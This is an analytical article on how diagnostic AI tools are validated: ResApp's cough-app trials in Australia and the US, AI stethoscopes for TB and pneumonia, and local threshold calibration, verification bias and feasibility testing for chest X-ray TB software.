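A study large enough to give a precise estimate may still have only an even chance of meeting its target. ResApp's Australian researchers expected agreement of at least 85% and wanted the lower end of the interval to clear 75%. They calculated that they needed 48 cases of each disease, which gives a margin of about 10 points. But an app whose true agreement was exactly 85% would score below 85% in about half of such studies, and the lower end of the interval would then fall below 75%.

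### ResApp in Perth

The app, from ResApp Health in Brisbane, picks five coughs out of a recording and turns each into numbers that describe its sound, much as speech recognition does. A separate neural network for each disease processes the numbers. The app then combines the results with a parent's answers to up to five questions, about fever, a runny nose, wheezing, a hoarse voice and the length of the illness, and gives a yes or no for each disease.

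In *A prospective multicentre study testing the diagnostic accuracy of an automated cough*, Porter, Abeyratne and colleagues (2019) tested an algorithm on 585 children at two Perth hospitals from December 2016 to August 2018. The company had developed the algorithm on 852 other children at the same hospitals. The study followed several of the rules well. Separate teams collected the data, built the algorithm, ran it and analysed the results, each blind to the others' work. Two paediatricians independently diagnosed every child from the full hospital records, with a third to break ties, and they finished before anyone ran the algorithm.

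The paper reports positive and negative "agreement", which are sensitivity and specificity measured against the panel's opinion. They were 87% and 85% for pneumonia, and 97% and 91% for asthma. Only 60 children had pneumonia, so the confidence interval around the 87% was wide, running from the pass mark of 75% up to 94%. The app flagged 52 children with pneumonia and about 76 without it, so about six in ten of its pneumonia alarms were false.

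The study was weaker in which children it included. They were a convenience sample, and more than 60% were already inpatients. Of the 659 children the researchers approached, 74 were left out of the analysis, 27 of them because their sound files were unusable. These 74 were younger on average than the rest. If pneumonia was as common among them as among the rest, and a clinic could not get a result from the app for any of them, its positive agreement would fall from 87% to 77%. The researchers also left "unsure" cases out of each disease's results. For asthma, this removed 55 children, whose wheeze had gone after treatment with a bronchodilator, a drug that opens the airways.

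The reference standard had problems too. The experts disagreed about three in ten children, whose cases went to a tie-breaking paediatrician. Croup was defined by a typical barking cough on the recording, so the panel and the app judged the same sound. The paper also gives no accuracy figure for the parents' answers alone, so readers cannot tell how much the coughs added.

The study was a fair test of whether the app worked in Perth, but its largest gap, which no analysis could fix, was the lack of testing in other settings. Children in the development and test groups came from the same two hospitals, and the test used one phone model, held by a specialist research nurse.

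### Two American studies

While the Perth study was still recruiting, ResApp began testing the app at Massachusetts General Hospital, the Cleveland Clinic and Texas Children's Hospital in a study called SMARTCOUGH-C. According to Small Caps, the study planned to enrol up to 1,500 children and used a range of smartphone models, with pneumonia as the main target. The company decided in advance that success would require both positive and negative agreement above 75%. Comstock reports in *ResApp blames data collection problems for failure of Smartcough-C trial* that the company had to enlarge the study because pneumonia was unusually rare for the season.

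In August 2017 ResApp announced that the SMARTCOUGH-C study had failed. The lower end of the interval fell below 75% for every disease, according to BiotechDispatch's *ResApp reports preliminary top-line results from SMARTCOUGH-C study*. Positive agreement for asthma was 36%. ResApp said the study failed because staff had treated many children before recording them, against instructions, and because many recordings contained another person's cough or too much background noise.

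ResApp then repeated the study as SMARTCOUGH-C-2, enrolling 1,470 children at three American hospitals between January and July 2018. It retrained the hospital staff, improved the recording software, and had one independent panel make all the diagnoses under less subjective definitions. Its quality checks rejected fewer than 3% of recordings, according to the company release in Style Magazine's *ResApp Completes Enrolment in SMARTCOUGH-C-2 Study* (2018), and its chief executive, Tony Keating, was confident that the earlier problems were under control.

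The results that October were better than in 2017 but well short of those in Perth. Agreement for pneumonia was below 70%. In *ResApp Health bounces back with 'positive top-line results' in adult respiratory disease*, Nicholas reports positive agreement of 73% to 78% and negative agreement of 71% to 86% for the diseases on which the app did best. Stockhead's *ResApp won't be diagnosing croup with its coughing smartphone app* reports that there were only 29 cases of croup, too few to judge the app on that disease.

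| | Perth, 2016–2018 | United States, 2017 | United States, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusable recordings | 4.1% | a high number | under 3% |
| Pneumonia, positive / negative agreement | 87% / 85% | missed the 75% target | below 70% |
| Asthma | 97% / 91% | 36% positive | 73–78% / 86% |
| Bronchiolitis | 84% / 81% | 80% / 95%, but few cases | below 70% |

ResApp called the 2018 results positive and applied to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to market the app for three broader diagnoses: asthma, lower respiratory disease and upper respiratory disease. The FDA refused in March 2020 because it wanted more evidence that the benefits outweighed the risks, according to BioWorld's *FDA rejects de novo application for Aussie digital health company*.

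The American results barely entered the medical literature. In the same month as the refusal, Health Technology Wales' *Point-of-care smartphone applications (ResAppDx-EU) for the diagnosis of acute respiratory disease* (2020) searched for evidence on the app, which already had a European safety mark. It found one published study, the one from Perth, and nothing on whether the app changed how doctors treated patients. *Predictive Ability of Artificial Intelligence Algorithms in Pediatric Respiratory Disease Diagnosis* (Abdelhalim, Osman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed cough programs for children and found six studies, with sensitivities of 82% to 94%. It rated the Perth study at low risk of bias on every count, including patient selection. It included neither American study, so anyone relying on the review would conclude that the approach had worked wherever researchers had tried it.

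### Later ResApp studies

The app's next good results also came from Australia. According to Nicholas, in a study of 979 adults it reached 88% positive and 89% negative agreement for lower respiratory disease, and more than 86% on both measures for pneumonia. Porter, Claxton and colleagues (2020), in *Diagnosing Chronic Obstructive Airway Disease on a Smartphone Using Patient-Reported Symptoms*, tested a COPD version on an independent set of patients. Porter, Brisbane and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnosing community-acquired pneumonia via a smartphone-based algorithm*, tested the app for pneumonia in primary and acute care. Both studies involved a Perth hospital that had also taken part in the children's study, and both teams included ResApp staff. In *Identifying acute exacerbations of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease using patient-reported symptoms*, the app correctly identified 82.6%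 of 86 COPD flare-ups and correctly ruled out a flare-up in 91.0% of 78 patients who were not having one.

In March 2022 ResApp announced a COVID-19 test and reported a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 80% in 741 people recorded in the United States and India, 446 of whom were infected. The figures came from cross-validation, according to BioSpectrum Asia's *Detecting COVID-19 using only a smartphone* (2022). In cross-validation, developers repeatedly train a model on part of a group and test it on the rest, so the people tested come from the same sites and recruitment as those in the training data. The AUC was 0.93 using coughs and symptoms together, and the company could pick its threshold afterwards from the full range, according to Lab Online's *Pfizer to acquire ResApp, developer of smartphone COVID test*.

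Pfizer agreed to pay a higher price for ResApp if an independent study of its test showed a sensitivity of at least 86% and a specificity of at least 71%. Stockhead reported that the study collected more than 1,300 new recordings with PCR results and found a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 58%. Pfizer cut its offer but completed the purchase that September for $179 million, according to Pulse+IT's *ResApp Health*.

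Suppose 1,000 people take the test and 100 of them are infected.

| Out of 1,000 people, 100 infected | Pilot (92% / 80%) | Independent study (84% / 58%) |
|---|---|---|
| Infected people whom the test flags | 92 | 84 |
| Infected people whom the test misses | 8 | 16 |
| False alarms | 180 | 378 |
| Share of flagged people who are infected | 34% | 18% |

ResApp intended the test to spare people an antigen or PCR test. On the pilot figures, 728 people could have skipped the antigen or PCR test, and about one in 91 of them would have been infected. On the independent figures, 538 could have skipped it, and about one in 34 would have been infected.

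Sensitivity and specificity both fell, which a badly placed threshold does not explain. The model had become worse at telling infected people from uninfected ones. If the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width, 84% and 58% correspond to an AUC of about 0.80.

ResApp then ran small studies in emergency departments that compared the app with a panel's diagnosis and kept its output from the treating staff. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *A Study Evaluating the Use of ResAppDx v2.0* lists the children's study as complete, with 75 patients, but gives no accuracy figures. The adult study ended when the sponsor closed down, before recruiting enough people for a meaningful analysis, according to the Health Research Authority's *ResAppDx-EU to diagnose respiratory disease in Adolescents/Adults*. AI Analytics' *A Study Evaluating the Use of ResAppDx v2.0*, a registry record for what looks like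 the same adult study, lists 171 people and an end date of February 2024.

### Faulty procedure, or a model that did not carry over

ResApp's explanation for its 2017 results deserves some credit. The company says it found the faults before it unblinded the data, which makes them less likely to be an excuse invented afterwards. The explanation also fits the 36% result, which was for asthma. A bronchodilator can stop a wheeze, so an app that looks for asthma in the sound of a cough would miss children who had already been given one. The Perth researchers had excluded such children.

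Faulty procedure explains much less of the 2018 results. The recordings were cleaner than in Perth, but the pneumonia result was still below 70%. Bronchiolitis went from the most promising result in the 2017 study to one of the worst in 2018, despite the improvements. The asthma result did recover, but ResApp had also said that it would retrain its algorithms on the 2017 data, so the recovery could be due to the better recordings, the new training or both.

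Alternatively, some of what the model learned from children in Perth may not have applied elsewhere, which its Australian test could not have revealed. The company's chief scientist, Udantha Abeyratne, partly conceded this in 2017 when he spoke of retraining the algorithms to capture differences in American patients and diagnostic practice.

The reference standard also differed. In Perth, a child with a cough and crackles in one part of the chest could count as having pneumonia without an X-ray. The registry record for the 2018 study, which Syfrah (2018) reproduces, defines pneumonia by WHO's X-ray criteria together with clinical signs. Some children will meet only one of these definitions, so an app trained on the Perth definition would agree less often with the American diagnoses even if it detected the same features in the coughs. Keating also suggested that clinical practice in the two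 countries differed.

Calling the early treatment a fault is also questionable, because emergency department staff are right to treat a wheezing child quickly. "We misjudged the complexities of the US emergency department system," Keating told Stockhead, in *ResApp plummets after follow up coughing app trial disappoints investors*. If the app works only on untreated children, that limits where it can be used, and a study that enforces perfect procedure would hide the limit.

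A few comparisons would separate the explanations, and most of them need no new patients:

- Analyse the clean recordings of untreated children from 2017 separately. If procedure was to blame, agreement in this group should be close to the Perth figures.
- Run the 2017 version and the retrained version on the same 2018 recordings. Any gain between the two comes from the retraining.
- Have one panel, blind to country, re-diagnose a mixture of Australian and American children under one definition. If the gap closes, the reference standard caused it.
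- Record new children in both countries with the same phone, before and after treatment, and run one locked version on all of them. A gap that survives this comes from the patients or the hospitals.

Until someone does this, the more likely explanation is that faulty procedure caused part of the 2017 failure, mainly for asthma, and that the 2018 shortfall came from a model or set of definitions that did not carry over. In a separate COVID-19 study, accuracy also fell between the developer's own data and someone else's.

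### Lung-sound studies in 2025 and 2026

The most careful recent study is Cox, Rani and colleagues' *Diagnostic accuracy of a commercial AI digital stethoscope for diagnosis of TB* (2025). It enrolled adults in South Africa, Uganda, Vietnam and Peru who had coughed for at least two weeks and had another sign of TB. Everyone gave sputum for culture and a molecular test. The manufacturer scored sounds recorded at six points on the chest without knowing who had TB.

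The researchers used a two-stage design, which saves money when a tool performs poorly. They would go on to the second stage only if the device correctly classified at least 22 of the first 30 people with TB and at least 47 of the first 90 without it. It correctly classified 26 and 49. In the second stage, it correctly classified 20 of 30 people with TB and 41 of 90 without it. Across both stages, its sensitivity was 77% and its specificity was 50%, below the 90% and 70% that WHO asks for. Its AUC was 0.66.

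The second stage is the better test because the manufacturer updated its model three times during the first. In the second stage, the device flagged 67% of the people with TB and 54% of those without it, a gap that could easily arise by chance in a group of 120. The decline from the first stage could also be due to chance, or to geography. The manufacturer had trained the model only on South Africans, and the second stage included more people from Peru and Vietnam, where the device detected five of eight cases in each country.

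Cox and colleagues are more hopeful than their figures warrant. The device's specificity was 50%, below the 65% to 95% they give for symptom screening, yet they suggest it may beat symptom screening on both sensitivity and specificity. They also expect fewer false alarms among healthier people in the community, which is plausible because the study's patients probably had other chest diseases that confused the model. But the device caught only 67% of people with low levels of TB in their sputum, against 87% of the others with TB, and community screening would find more people with low levels. A major strength of the study is that its main analysis includes the 30 recordings spoiled by noise, movement or talking. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* (2026) describes AI stethoscopes for TB as early-stage research with no established role in screening.

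Hoekstra, Chagomerana and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of an artificial intelligence algorithm for interpreting lung sounds from children*, tested only whether an algorithm agreed with doctors about lung sounds recorded in Malawi. A physician recorded six chest positions in each of 100 children in hospital with severe pneumonia, and a panel of doctors who knew nothing else about the child labelled each recording normal or abnormal. The algorithm correctly identified 80.3% of the abnormal recordings and 87.2% of the normal ones. When one abnormal position was enough to classify a child as abnormal, it correctly identified 96.3% of abnormal children and 66.7% of normal ones. Specificity was lower per child because each extra position adds another chance of a false alarm. If the errors were independent, a specificity of 87.2% at each of six positions would mean correctly classifying only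 44% of children whose recordings were all normal.

Every child in the study had pneumonia, so the study did not test whether the algorithm can tell pneumonia from other illnesses. The panel judged only 15 children to have normal lungs, which makes the 66.7% very uncertain. The panel also excluded 12% of the recordings as uninterpretable before the algorithm processed any. A health worker in a village would have no panel to do that, and the algorithm has not been trained to recognise a bad recording. Hoekstra and colleagues list this as their next step.

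Rasmussen, Zaslavsky and colleagues (2026) describe *Physiologically Informed Digital Auscultation for Pneumonia Detection in Long-term Care Residents* as a prospective study, but its design does not qualify as prospective validation. They recorded 185 residents of a Japanese nursing home between December 2025 and June 2026, then trained and tested their model on those same residents by cross-validation. The study had no locked model, external test or preregistration. The recordings were new, but the accuracy figure is the same kind that ResApp reported for its COVID-19 pilot.

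The study is sensible as development work. The researchers kept each resident's recordings together, compared pneumonia with other respiratory illness rather than with good health, and got a believable AUC of 0.77 from sound alone. Sensitivity was 69% and specificity 85%, with the X-ray as the reference standard. Ordinary listening with a stethoscope has a sensitivity of about 37% and a specificity of about 89% in adults with acute lung disease, according to *Longitudinal Multimodal Assessment in Severe Pneumonia* (2026). The model may therefore be an improvement, although the two sets of figures come from different patients. Training the model on the clinicians' diagnoses instead of the X-rays lowered its accuracy from 78% to 71%.

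| Study | Patients | Model locked | Failed recordings | Sensitivity / specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cox and colleagues, TB | 240 adults with symptoms, four countries | Only in the second stage | Counted | 77% / 50% |
| Hoekstra and colleagues, abnormal sounds | 100 children with severe pneumonia | Unclear | Left out | 96% / 67% per child |
| Rasmussen and colleagues, pneumonia | 185 residents of one nursing home | No | Some kept despite a recording fault | 69% / 85% |
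| Swaasa cough study, any lung condition | Consecutive patients, plus healthy relatives | Yes | Left out | 92% / 81% |

Of the four studies, only the Swaasa study locked its model beforehand, but it also had the easiest comparison group. Cox and colleagues used the hardest comparison group, kept the failed recordings, and reported the lowest specificity. Differences in design could account for much of the gap between those two tools, so readers can't use the table to rank them.

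The next step for the nursing-home model would be to test it, unchanged, on residents of other homes. That would take more people than the 90% example suggests, because the number of cases required by Buderer's formula is highest when sensitivity is near 50%. Estimating a sensitivity of 69% to within 5 points requires about 330 cases. If four in ten residents with symptoms have pneumonia on an X-ray, as in this study, that means about 800 residents with symptoms, more than four times as many as Rasmussen and colleagues recorded.

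## Local validation of chest X-ray software for tuberculosis

Chest X-ray software is further along than cough or lung-sound tools. Several products have met WHO's minimum for a TB triage test on patients from several countries. But the published figures are averages over many sites, and they may not hold at a single clinic with its own X-ray machine and patients and one threshold. Scott, Perumal and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical evaluation of computer-aided digital x-ray detection of pulmonary tuberculosis*, found that one of the best products, used at its developer's threshold, missed nearly four in ten TB cases in South African communities.

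### Seven products in seven countries

*A multi-country head-to-head accuracy comparison* (Worodria, Castro and colleagues, 2026) tested seven products on X-rays from 3,901 adults who had coughed for at least two weeks and had come to outpatient clinics in India, Madagascar, the Philippines, South Africa, Tanzania, Uganda or Vietnam. Each product was set to catch 90% of TB cases. CAD4TB then correctly cleared the most people without TB, 73.5%, and qXR and INSIGHT CXR also reached WHO's 70% target. DrAid, Genki, InferRead and Radify did not, and the weakest product cleared 30.9%. If 220 of every 1,000 such patients had TB, the best product would send about 207 people without TB for a sputum test and the weakest about 539.

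Those figures show how well each product can perform with a threshold chosen for these patients as a group, but a single threshold worked unevenly within the group. *Beyond overall accuracy* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a review of how CAD performs in different populations, found that accuracy varied substantially by country. The software also missed more cases among women and people with HIV, and gave more false alarms among men, older people and people who had had TB before.

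Separate thresholds reduced the differences between countries and between most groups, but did not help with people living with HIV, people aged 50 and over, or people with past TB. This is a serious limitation, because 21% of the patients had had TB before and 13% had HIV. Old TB leaves scars that resemble active disease, so the scores of ill and healthy people overlap. No threshold will separate them well, because any change that reduces missed cases adds false alarms. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which two programs, set to catch about 90% of cases, cleared roughly 60% of people with no history of TB but only 22% to 24% of people who had had it before.

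### CAD against two blood tests

*Diagnostic Accuracy of Tuberculosis Screening Tests in a Prospective Multinational Cohort* (Crowder, Thangakunam and colleagues, 2024) compared CAD with blood tests, which need no X-ray machine. The study enrolled consecutive adults with at least two weeks of cough at primary health centres in the Philippines, Vietnam, South Africa, Uganda and India. The analysis covers 1,392 people, 303 of whom had TB confirmed by a molecular sputum test or a culture. Each person had two blood tests and an X-ray scored by CAD4TB. One blood test, Xpert Host Response, measures the activity of a few of the patient's own genes. The other measures C-reactive protein, a general marker of inflammation.

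With each test set to catch 90% of TB cases, CAD4TB correctly ruled out TB in 70.3% of people without it, compared with 65.1% for Xpert Host Response and 49.7% for C-reactive protein. Only CAD4TB reached WHO's 70% target, and the lower bound of its confidence interval was 67.5%. The researchers chose all three cut-offs on the same patients they used to report accuracy. They also picked CAD4TB from five products because it had done best in an earlier version of the comparison by Worodria and colleagues. This selection slightly favours CAD.

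Specificity rose to 79.6% when CAD was combined with Xpert Host Response and a person counted as positive if either test was positive. Among 1,000 patients, 100 of them with TB, 274 would be sent for a sputum test, compared with 357 using CAD alone. But about three quarters of patients would need both screening tests, and Crowder and colleagues expect cost to be a major obstacle.

The combination also shows how badly one set of cut-offs can fail in one country. It detected all 23 TB cases in India but only 18 of 29 in the Philippines. The numbers are small, and the confidence interval for the Philippines runs from 42% to 79%. A difference in prevalence can't explain the gap, because 9% of participants in each country had TB. A likelier explanation is that the Philippine patients were less ill. Culture alone identified seven of the 29 Philippine cases, compared with one of the 23 in India,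 and culture can detect smaller amounts of bacteria than the molecular test.

### Why the same score means different things

A CAD score ranks X-rays by how suspicious they look. It is not a probability of TB, and each product has its own scale. Stop TB Partnership warns that a score of 30 from one program does not indicate the same likelihood of TB as a score of 30 from another. In *Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey*, Chen and colleagues tested 12 products on X-rays from 774 South Africans. At a threshold score of 0.5, sensitivity ranged from under 50% to 89.1%.

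The probability of TB at a given score also depends on the patient. *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, a study of community screening in Uganda with qXR, reports that among people who scored 0.9 or more and gave a sputum sample, 37% of those under 40 had TB, compared with 16% of those aged 40 and over. Older people have more lung scars and other lung conditions that raise the score.

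HIV tends to lower the software's sensitivity because TB forms fewer cavities in people with HIV, which makes it harder to see on an X-ray. Chen and colleagues describe a pooled analysis of individual patients in which two products were about 13 percentage points less sensitive in people with HIV, while a third showed no clear difference. A clinic with many HIV-positive patients could therefore miss more cases than the published average suggests, and how many more would depend on the product.

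*Independent evaluation of 12 artificial intelligence solutions for the detection of tuberculosis* found that the X-ray equipment also affected the performance of some products. In the five-country cohort, staff in Uganda took 91% of their X-rays on film and scanned them, while the other four countries used only digital machines. Any difference in performance between Uganda and the other countries could come from the patients, the scanning or both.

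Even if none of this changed the scores, local prevalence would change the share of flagged people who have TB. Prevalence also tends to vary with severity. Community screening finds people earlier in the disease, when the X-ray may look almost normal.

### From clinics to communities

Scott and colleagues tested the same major version of CAD4TB as the five-country cohort, using data from five community screening studies in South Africa. They compared 501 people who had confirmed TB with 938 people who had negative sputum tests and were chosen at random from each study. The AUC was 0.83, compared with 0.90 in the cohort. More than half of the people with TB had no symptoms.

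At the developer's threshold of 50 on a 100-point scale, the program caught 62.1% of the South African cases and cleared 89.7% of the people without TB. To catch 90% of cases, the researchers had to lower the threshold to 5, and the program then cleared only 44.9% of the people without TB. A threshold of 28.6 had been low enough in the five-country cohort. Scott and colleagues also cite a survey in Lesotho that needed a threshold of 9.

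Accuracy was lower in people over 55 (AUC 0.76, compared with 0.85 in younger people), in people with HIV (0.76 compared with 0.85), in people with past TB (0.77 compared with 0.84) and in people without symptoms (0.79 compared with 0.85). A human reader did no better overall. Referring everyone whose X-ray an expert called abnormal would have caught 85.6% of cases with a specificity of 49.8%, compared with a specificity of 54.1% for CAD set to catch 85.4%.

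The researchers then modelled the cost of screening 10,000 people, 100 of whom have TB. One option was to give everyone Xpert Ultra, a molecular sputum test. The other options were to give it only to people whose CAD score was above a threshold.

| Who gets the sputum test | Sputum tests | TB cases found | Total cost | Cost per case found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10,000 | 65 | $305,338 | $4,698 |
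| Score of 5 or more | 5,545 | 59 | $220,036 | $3,745 |
| Score of 24 or more | 2,987 | 50 | $145,636 | $2,940 |
| Score of 50 or more | 1,082 | 40 | $89,086 | $2,207 |

A programme deciding whether to lower its threshold needs the cost of each extra case, which the last column doesn't show, even though the highest threshold looks best there. Lowering the threshold from 50 to 24 costs roughly $6,000 for each additional case found, and lowering it from 24 to 5 costs roughly $8,000. Testing everyone costs about $14,000 for each further case. The model leaves out the later costs of missed cases, including the costs of the infections they cause, so its results aren't enough to decide which threshold is worth the money.

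Scott and colleagues also found that a threshold of 5 detected all 44 people in a subgroup who were probably infectious. This is encouraging for stopping transmission, but one of their criteria for infectiousness was a cavity on the X-ray, which is the kind of damage the software detects most easily.

Specificity in a whole community would probably be higher than the 44.9% found in this study. The study's participants without TB had mostly qualified for a sputum test because of symptoms, a risk factor or an abnormal X-ray, and an expert called half of their X-rays abnormal. The study left out 31,704 people who had screened negative, most of whom would probably have had low scores. In real use, the software might therefore send far fewer people without TB for testing than the cost model assumes.

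### When only people with high scores get the confirming test

Partial verification bias arises when the tool's result, or something linked to it, determines who gets the reference standard. It is hard to avoid in community screening, where few people have TB and sputum tests cost money. In the Kenyan survey behind *Accuracy of computer-aided chest X-ray in community-based tuberculosis screening*, only 14.5% of the 61,848 people with a usable X-ray had their sputum tested.

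The Ugandan team screened 52,835 people aged 15 and over, with or without symptoms. For most of the study, they asked for sputum only from people who scored at least 0.1 out of 1. About 83% scored below that and were not asked for a sample, so the researchers had to assume how many of them had TB. Their main assumption was 0.1%, based on another Ugandan study that had tested everyone, and they also tried 0.3%, the national prevalence.

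| People counted | Sensitivity at a threshold of 0.5 | Specificity at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Only those with a sputum result | 86% | 66% |
| Everyone, if 0.1% of the untested had TB | 79% | 95% |
| Everyone, if 0.3% of the untested had TB | 66% | 95% |

The first row uses counts of people with sputum results, and the others are the researchers' estimates. Leaving out the untested people inflates sensitivity, but it also greatly understates specificity, because most healthy people have low scores and are missing from the count. This explains why studies of the same product can report specificities from under 50% to more than 80% at about 90% sensitivity.

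Treating every untested person as free of TB corrects the specificity but leaves the sensitivity too high. Statistical models can instead treat each person's true TB status as unknown and infer it from symptoms, X-rays and whatever sputum results exist. *Simultaneous alleviation of verification and reference standard biases* used such a model to estimate that a screening study had missed up to 15.3% of its TB cases by not testing some participants, with an uncertainty range of 5.0% to 36.4%. Chen and colleagues report that the estimated prevalence in the Lesotho survey ranged from 0.83% to 2.72%, depending on how untested people were handled. With that much uncertainty, a model is a poor substitute for testing some of the people with low scores.

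Testing some of the people who scored below 0.1 would not have been very expensive in Uganda, where the team obtained 7,219 valid sputum results. If they had also tested 3,000 of these people at random and found three with TB, the 95% confidence interval would have run from about 0.02% to 0.29%, nearly ruling out the pessimistic assumption. They would have needed to confirm any positives by culture, because with so little TB in this group, even a low false-positive rate on the molecular test could produce more false positives than real cases.

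### One threshold or several

A universal threshold applies one score to everyone, while a stratified threshold varies with characteristics such as age or sex. The Ugandan researchers set stratified thresholds so that a person scoring exactly at the threshold would have the same chance of having TB in every group. They estimated how that chance rose with the score in each of four groups, then found the score at which it reached 2%, or 50 sputum tests for each case found among people with that score. They repeated this at 1%. For comparison, they found the universal threshold that would send the same number of people without TB for testing.

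| Group | Threshold at a 2% chance of TB | Threshold at a 1% chance of TB |
|---|---|---|
| Men aged 15–39 | 0.47 | 0.11 |
| Men aged 40 and over | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| Women aged 15–39 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| Women aged 40 and over | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| Matching universal threshold | 0.65 | 0.26 |
| Sensitivity, stratified / universal | 76.9% / 75.0% | 85.1% / 83.5% |

The gain from stratifying is small. At the 2% level, stratifying finds about eight more cases among the 52,835 people screened, with no more false alarms. At the 1% level, the difference could easily be due to chance. Thresholds set by age alone were no better than a universal one. The researchers measured the gain in the same participants they used to set the thresholds, so it may be smaller in new participants. Lowering the universal threshold from 0.65 to 0.26 would find about 36 more cases but require roughly 2,700 more sputum tests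 on people without TB.

Setting thresholds by sex also involves a choice, not shown by the accuracy figures, between finding the most cases and catching the same share of cases in each sex. The Ugandan rule finds the most cases for a fixed number of tests. Because TB was about four times as common in men, the rule sets a higher threshold for women, so women with TB are more likely to go untested. Catching the same share in both sexes might require a lower threshold for women. In the five-country cohort, the combined test caught 94.2% of cases in men and 81.4% in women, and equalising those shares would have required cut-offs that were easier for women to meet.

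Staff already record age and sex, and the Ugandan researchers expect that using them would add very little cost. Crowder and colleagues consider separate cut-offs "likely impractical" because they complicate both validation and daily use. Both views are reasonable, but most programmes would do better to get one threshold right first because the gain is so small.

HIV status is harder to use. About 45% of the Ugandan participants did not know theirs, so the team did not stratify by it. A programme that wanted to would have to offer HIV tests alongside the X-rays and run a larger study. In an example from WHO's *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters*, a country that wants a separate HIV threshold and expects 70% sensitivity needs 323 people with TB and 323 without TB in each of two groups, people with and without HIV, or 1,292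 in all.

A lower threshold would not fully solve the problem either. Chen and colleagues cite a Zambian study in which CAD had 90% sensitivity and 72% specificity in HIV-negative people, but 82% and 65% in people with HIV. Lowering the threshold to recover the lost sensitivity would further reduce specificity, which is already below target. Chen and colleagues recommend that a low score never delay a sputum test that an HIV-positive patient needs for other reasons. For people with past TB, they suggest comparing the new X-ray with old ones instead of raising the threshold, because a higher threshold could miss a relapse.

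A statistical model that combines the software's score with age, sex, HIV status and past TB might do better than separate thresholds. In one analysis of stored data, this raised specificity by about five percentage points at 90% sensitivity. That result is not reliable until researchers have locked the model and tested it on new patients.

### How to run a local threshold study

A programme has to start the study by stating who it will screen, which product and version it will use, and what will happen to people above and below the threshold. It can't use results from a city hospital to set the threshold for a village campaign, even in the same country. WHO advises a separate study wherever the setting or the target population differs substantially.

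Staff enrol everyone eligible, in order of arrival, and take the X-rays on the machine the programme will use. The software scores each image, and staff collect sputum from every participant whatever the score. Laboratory staff should not know the scores.

WHO's sample-size table matches Buderer's formula. Estimating a sensitivity of 90% to within five percentage points takes about 138 people with TB, which means enrolling 6,900 people where 2% have the disease. WHO warns that the cost may become prohibitive where prevalence is below 1%. It also allows a cheaper design that needs only 276 people, half with known TB and half without, but people selected this way may not resemble the population to be screened.

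Testing only a random sample of people with low scores also saves money. At a prevalence of 0.5%, a full study needs 27,600 people. If 17% scored above a low provisional mark, as in Uganda, and staff tested all of them and one in five of the rest, the study would need about 9,300 sputum tests. Each case found in the sample would count as five, so one case more or fewer would change the estimated sensitivity by three or four percentage points. The sample should be larger if the programme wants to rely on a negative result.

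The team should set a target sensitivity before looking at the results, then choose the highest threshold that reaches it. It can then work out how many people the programme would send for testing and whether the laboratory could test them all. If not, the programme may have to accept a lower sensitivity, and should say so openly instead of keeping the developer's default.

A 90% threshold set on 138 cases is the score that misses the 14 lowest-scoring cases, so it depends heavily on a few patients. Its true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 85% to 95%. The team should therefore fix the threshold, enrol new patients at the same site, and count how many cases it catches. A check with 50 new cases would estimate a sensitivity of 90% only to within about eight points, so it could reveal only a large error.

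Many programmes will find this too demanding. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler method that the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières used in a poor district of Manila. Before the software arrived, the radiologists on its mobile screening truck had sent 35% of people for a sputum test. The team ran stored X-rays through CAD4TB and chose a threshold of 25, which would have referred the same share. Two weeks into live use the referral rate was 37.5%, so they raised the threshold to 28, then to 32 about eight months later. Referrals fell below 25%, and the share of screened people found to have TB fell from 4.9% to 4.2%.

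This method keeps the workload under control and needs no special study, but it doesn't measure sensitivity. The software and the radiologists could each refer 35% of people but choose different people. The fall in cases found, about seven per 1,000 people screened, could mean that the higher threshold missed people with TB or that fewer ill people came. People with symptoms gave sputum whatever their score, which provides a partial check, but people with low scores and no symptoms did not. Testing a random sample of that group would have shown how many cases the higher threshold missed.

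A threshold may need to be reset, as happened in a screening trial in southern Africa, and a software update can make an old one unsuitable. Chen and colleagues describe an update to Lunit's program that raised the median score from 0.35 to 0.61. With the old threshold, specificity would have fallen from 45.8% to 23.1%. Where few people have TB, that would raise the share sent for a sputum test from about 54% to about 77%. A new threshold restored 90% sensitivity, but specificity was not significantly better than before the update. A site that keeps the X-rays and sputum results from its threshold study can test each new version on them before switching.

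## Feasibility studies of whether staff can and do use the tool

Even a carefully chosen threshold won't help a clinic if staff can't get usable recordings or stop using the tool after a few months. Feasibility studies therefore measure how many patients give a usable recording or image, how much time the tool adds to each visit, and how often the device or network fails. They also record how much training staff need, who has to act on a flagged result, and how many people still use the tool months later. Most of this needs no reference standard, so a feasibility study is cheaper than an accuracy study, but it can't show whether the tool's results are correct.

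### Getting a usable recording

Ferreira-Cardoso, Jácome and colleagues in Porto, Portugal, tested whether an ordinary phone could substitute for a stethoscope (*Lung Auscultation Using the Smartphone*, 2021). Clinicians pressed their own phones, eight different models, against four places on the neck and chest of 134 hospital patients. Independent listeners judged 73% of the 1,060 recordings good enough to use, and 92% of patients had at least one usable recording. The team had recruited 142 patients but lost the recordings of eight, partly to failed uploads and corrupted files. Counting those eight, 87% of patients had a usable recording.

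A usable recording may still miss what a doctor would hear. The clinicians also listened with a normal stethoscope, and the two methods agreed on whether a patient had wheezes or crackles in 65% of cases. They would have agreed about 57% of the time by chance, because the stethoscope picked up such sounds in 26% of patients and the phone in 35%.

The same group then tested parents, who would use such an app at home. Santos-Silva, Ferreira-Cardoso and colleagues (2024), in *Feasibility and Acceptability of Pediatric Smartphone Lung Auscultation by Parents*, asked a doctor and then a parent to record each of 46 children. About 77% of the parents' recordings were usable, compared with 85% of the doctors'. A program that needs clean recordings from all four sites would have had them for 60% of children when parents recorded and 67% when doctors did. Nearly all the parents found the app easy to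 use, but they had used it only once, in a quiet hospital room, after a short lesson.

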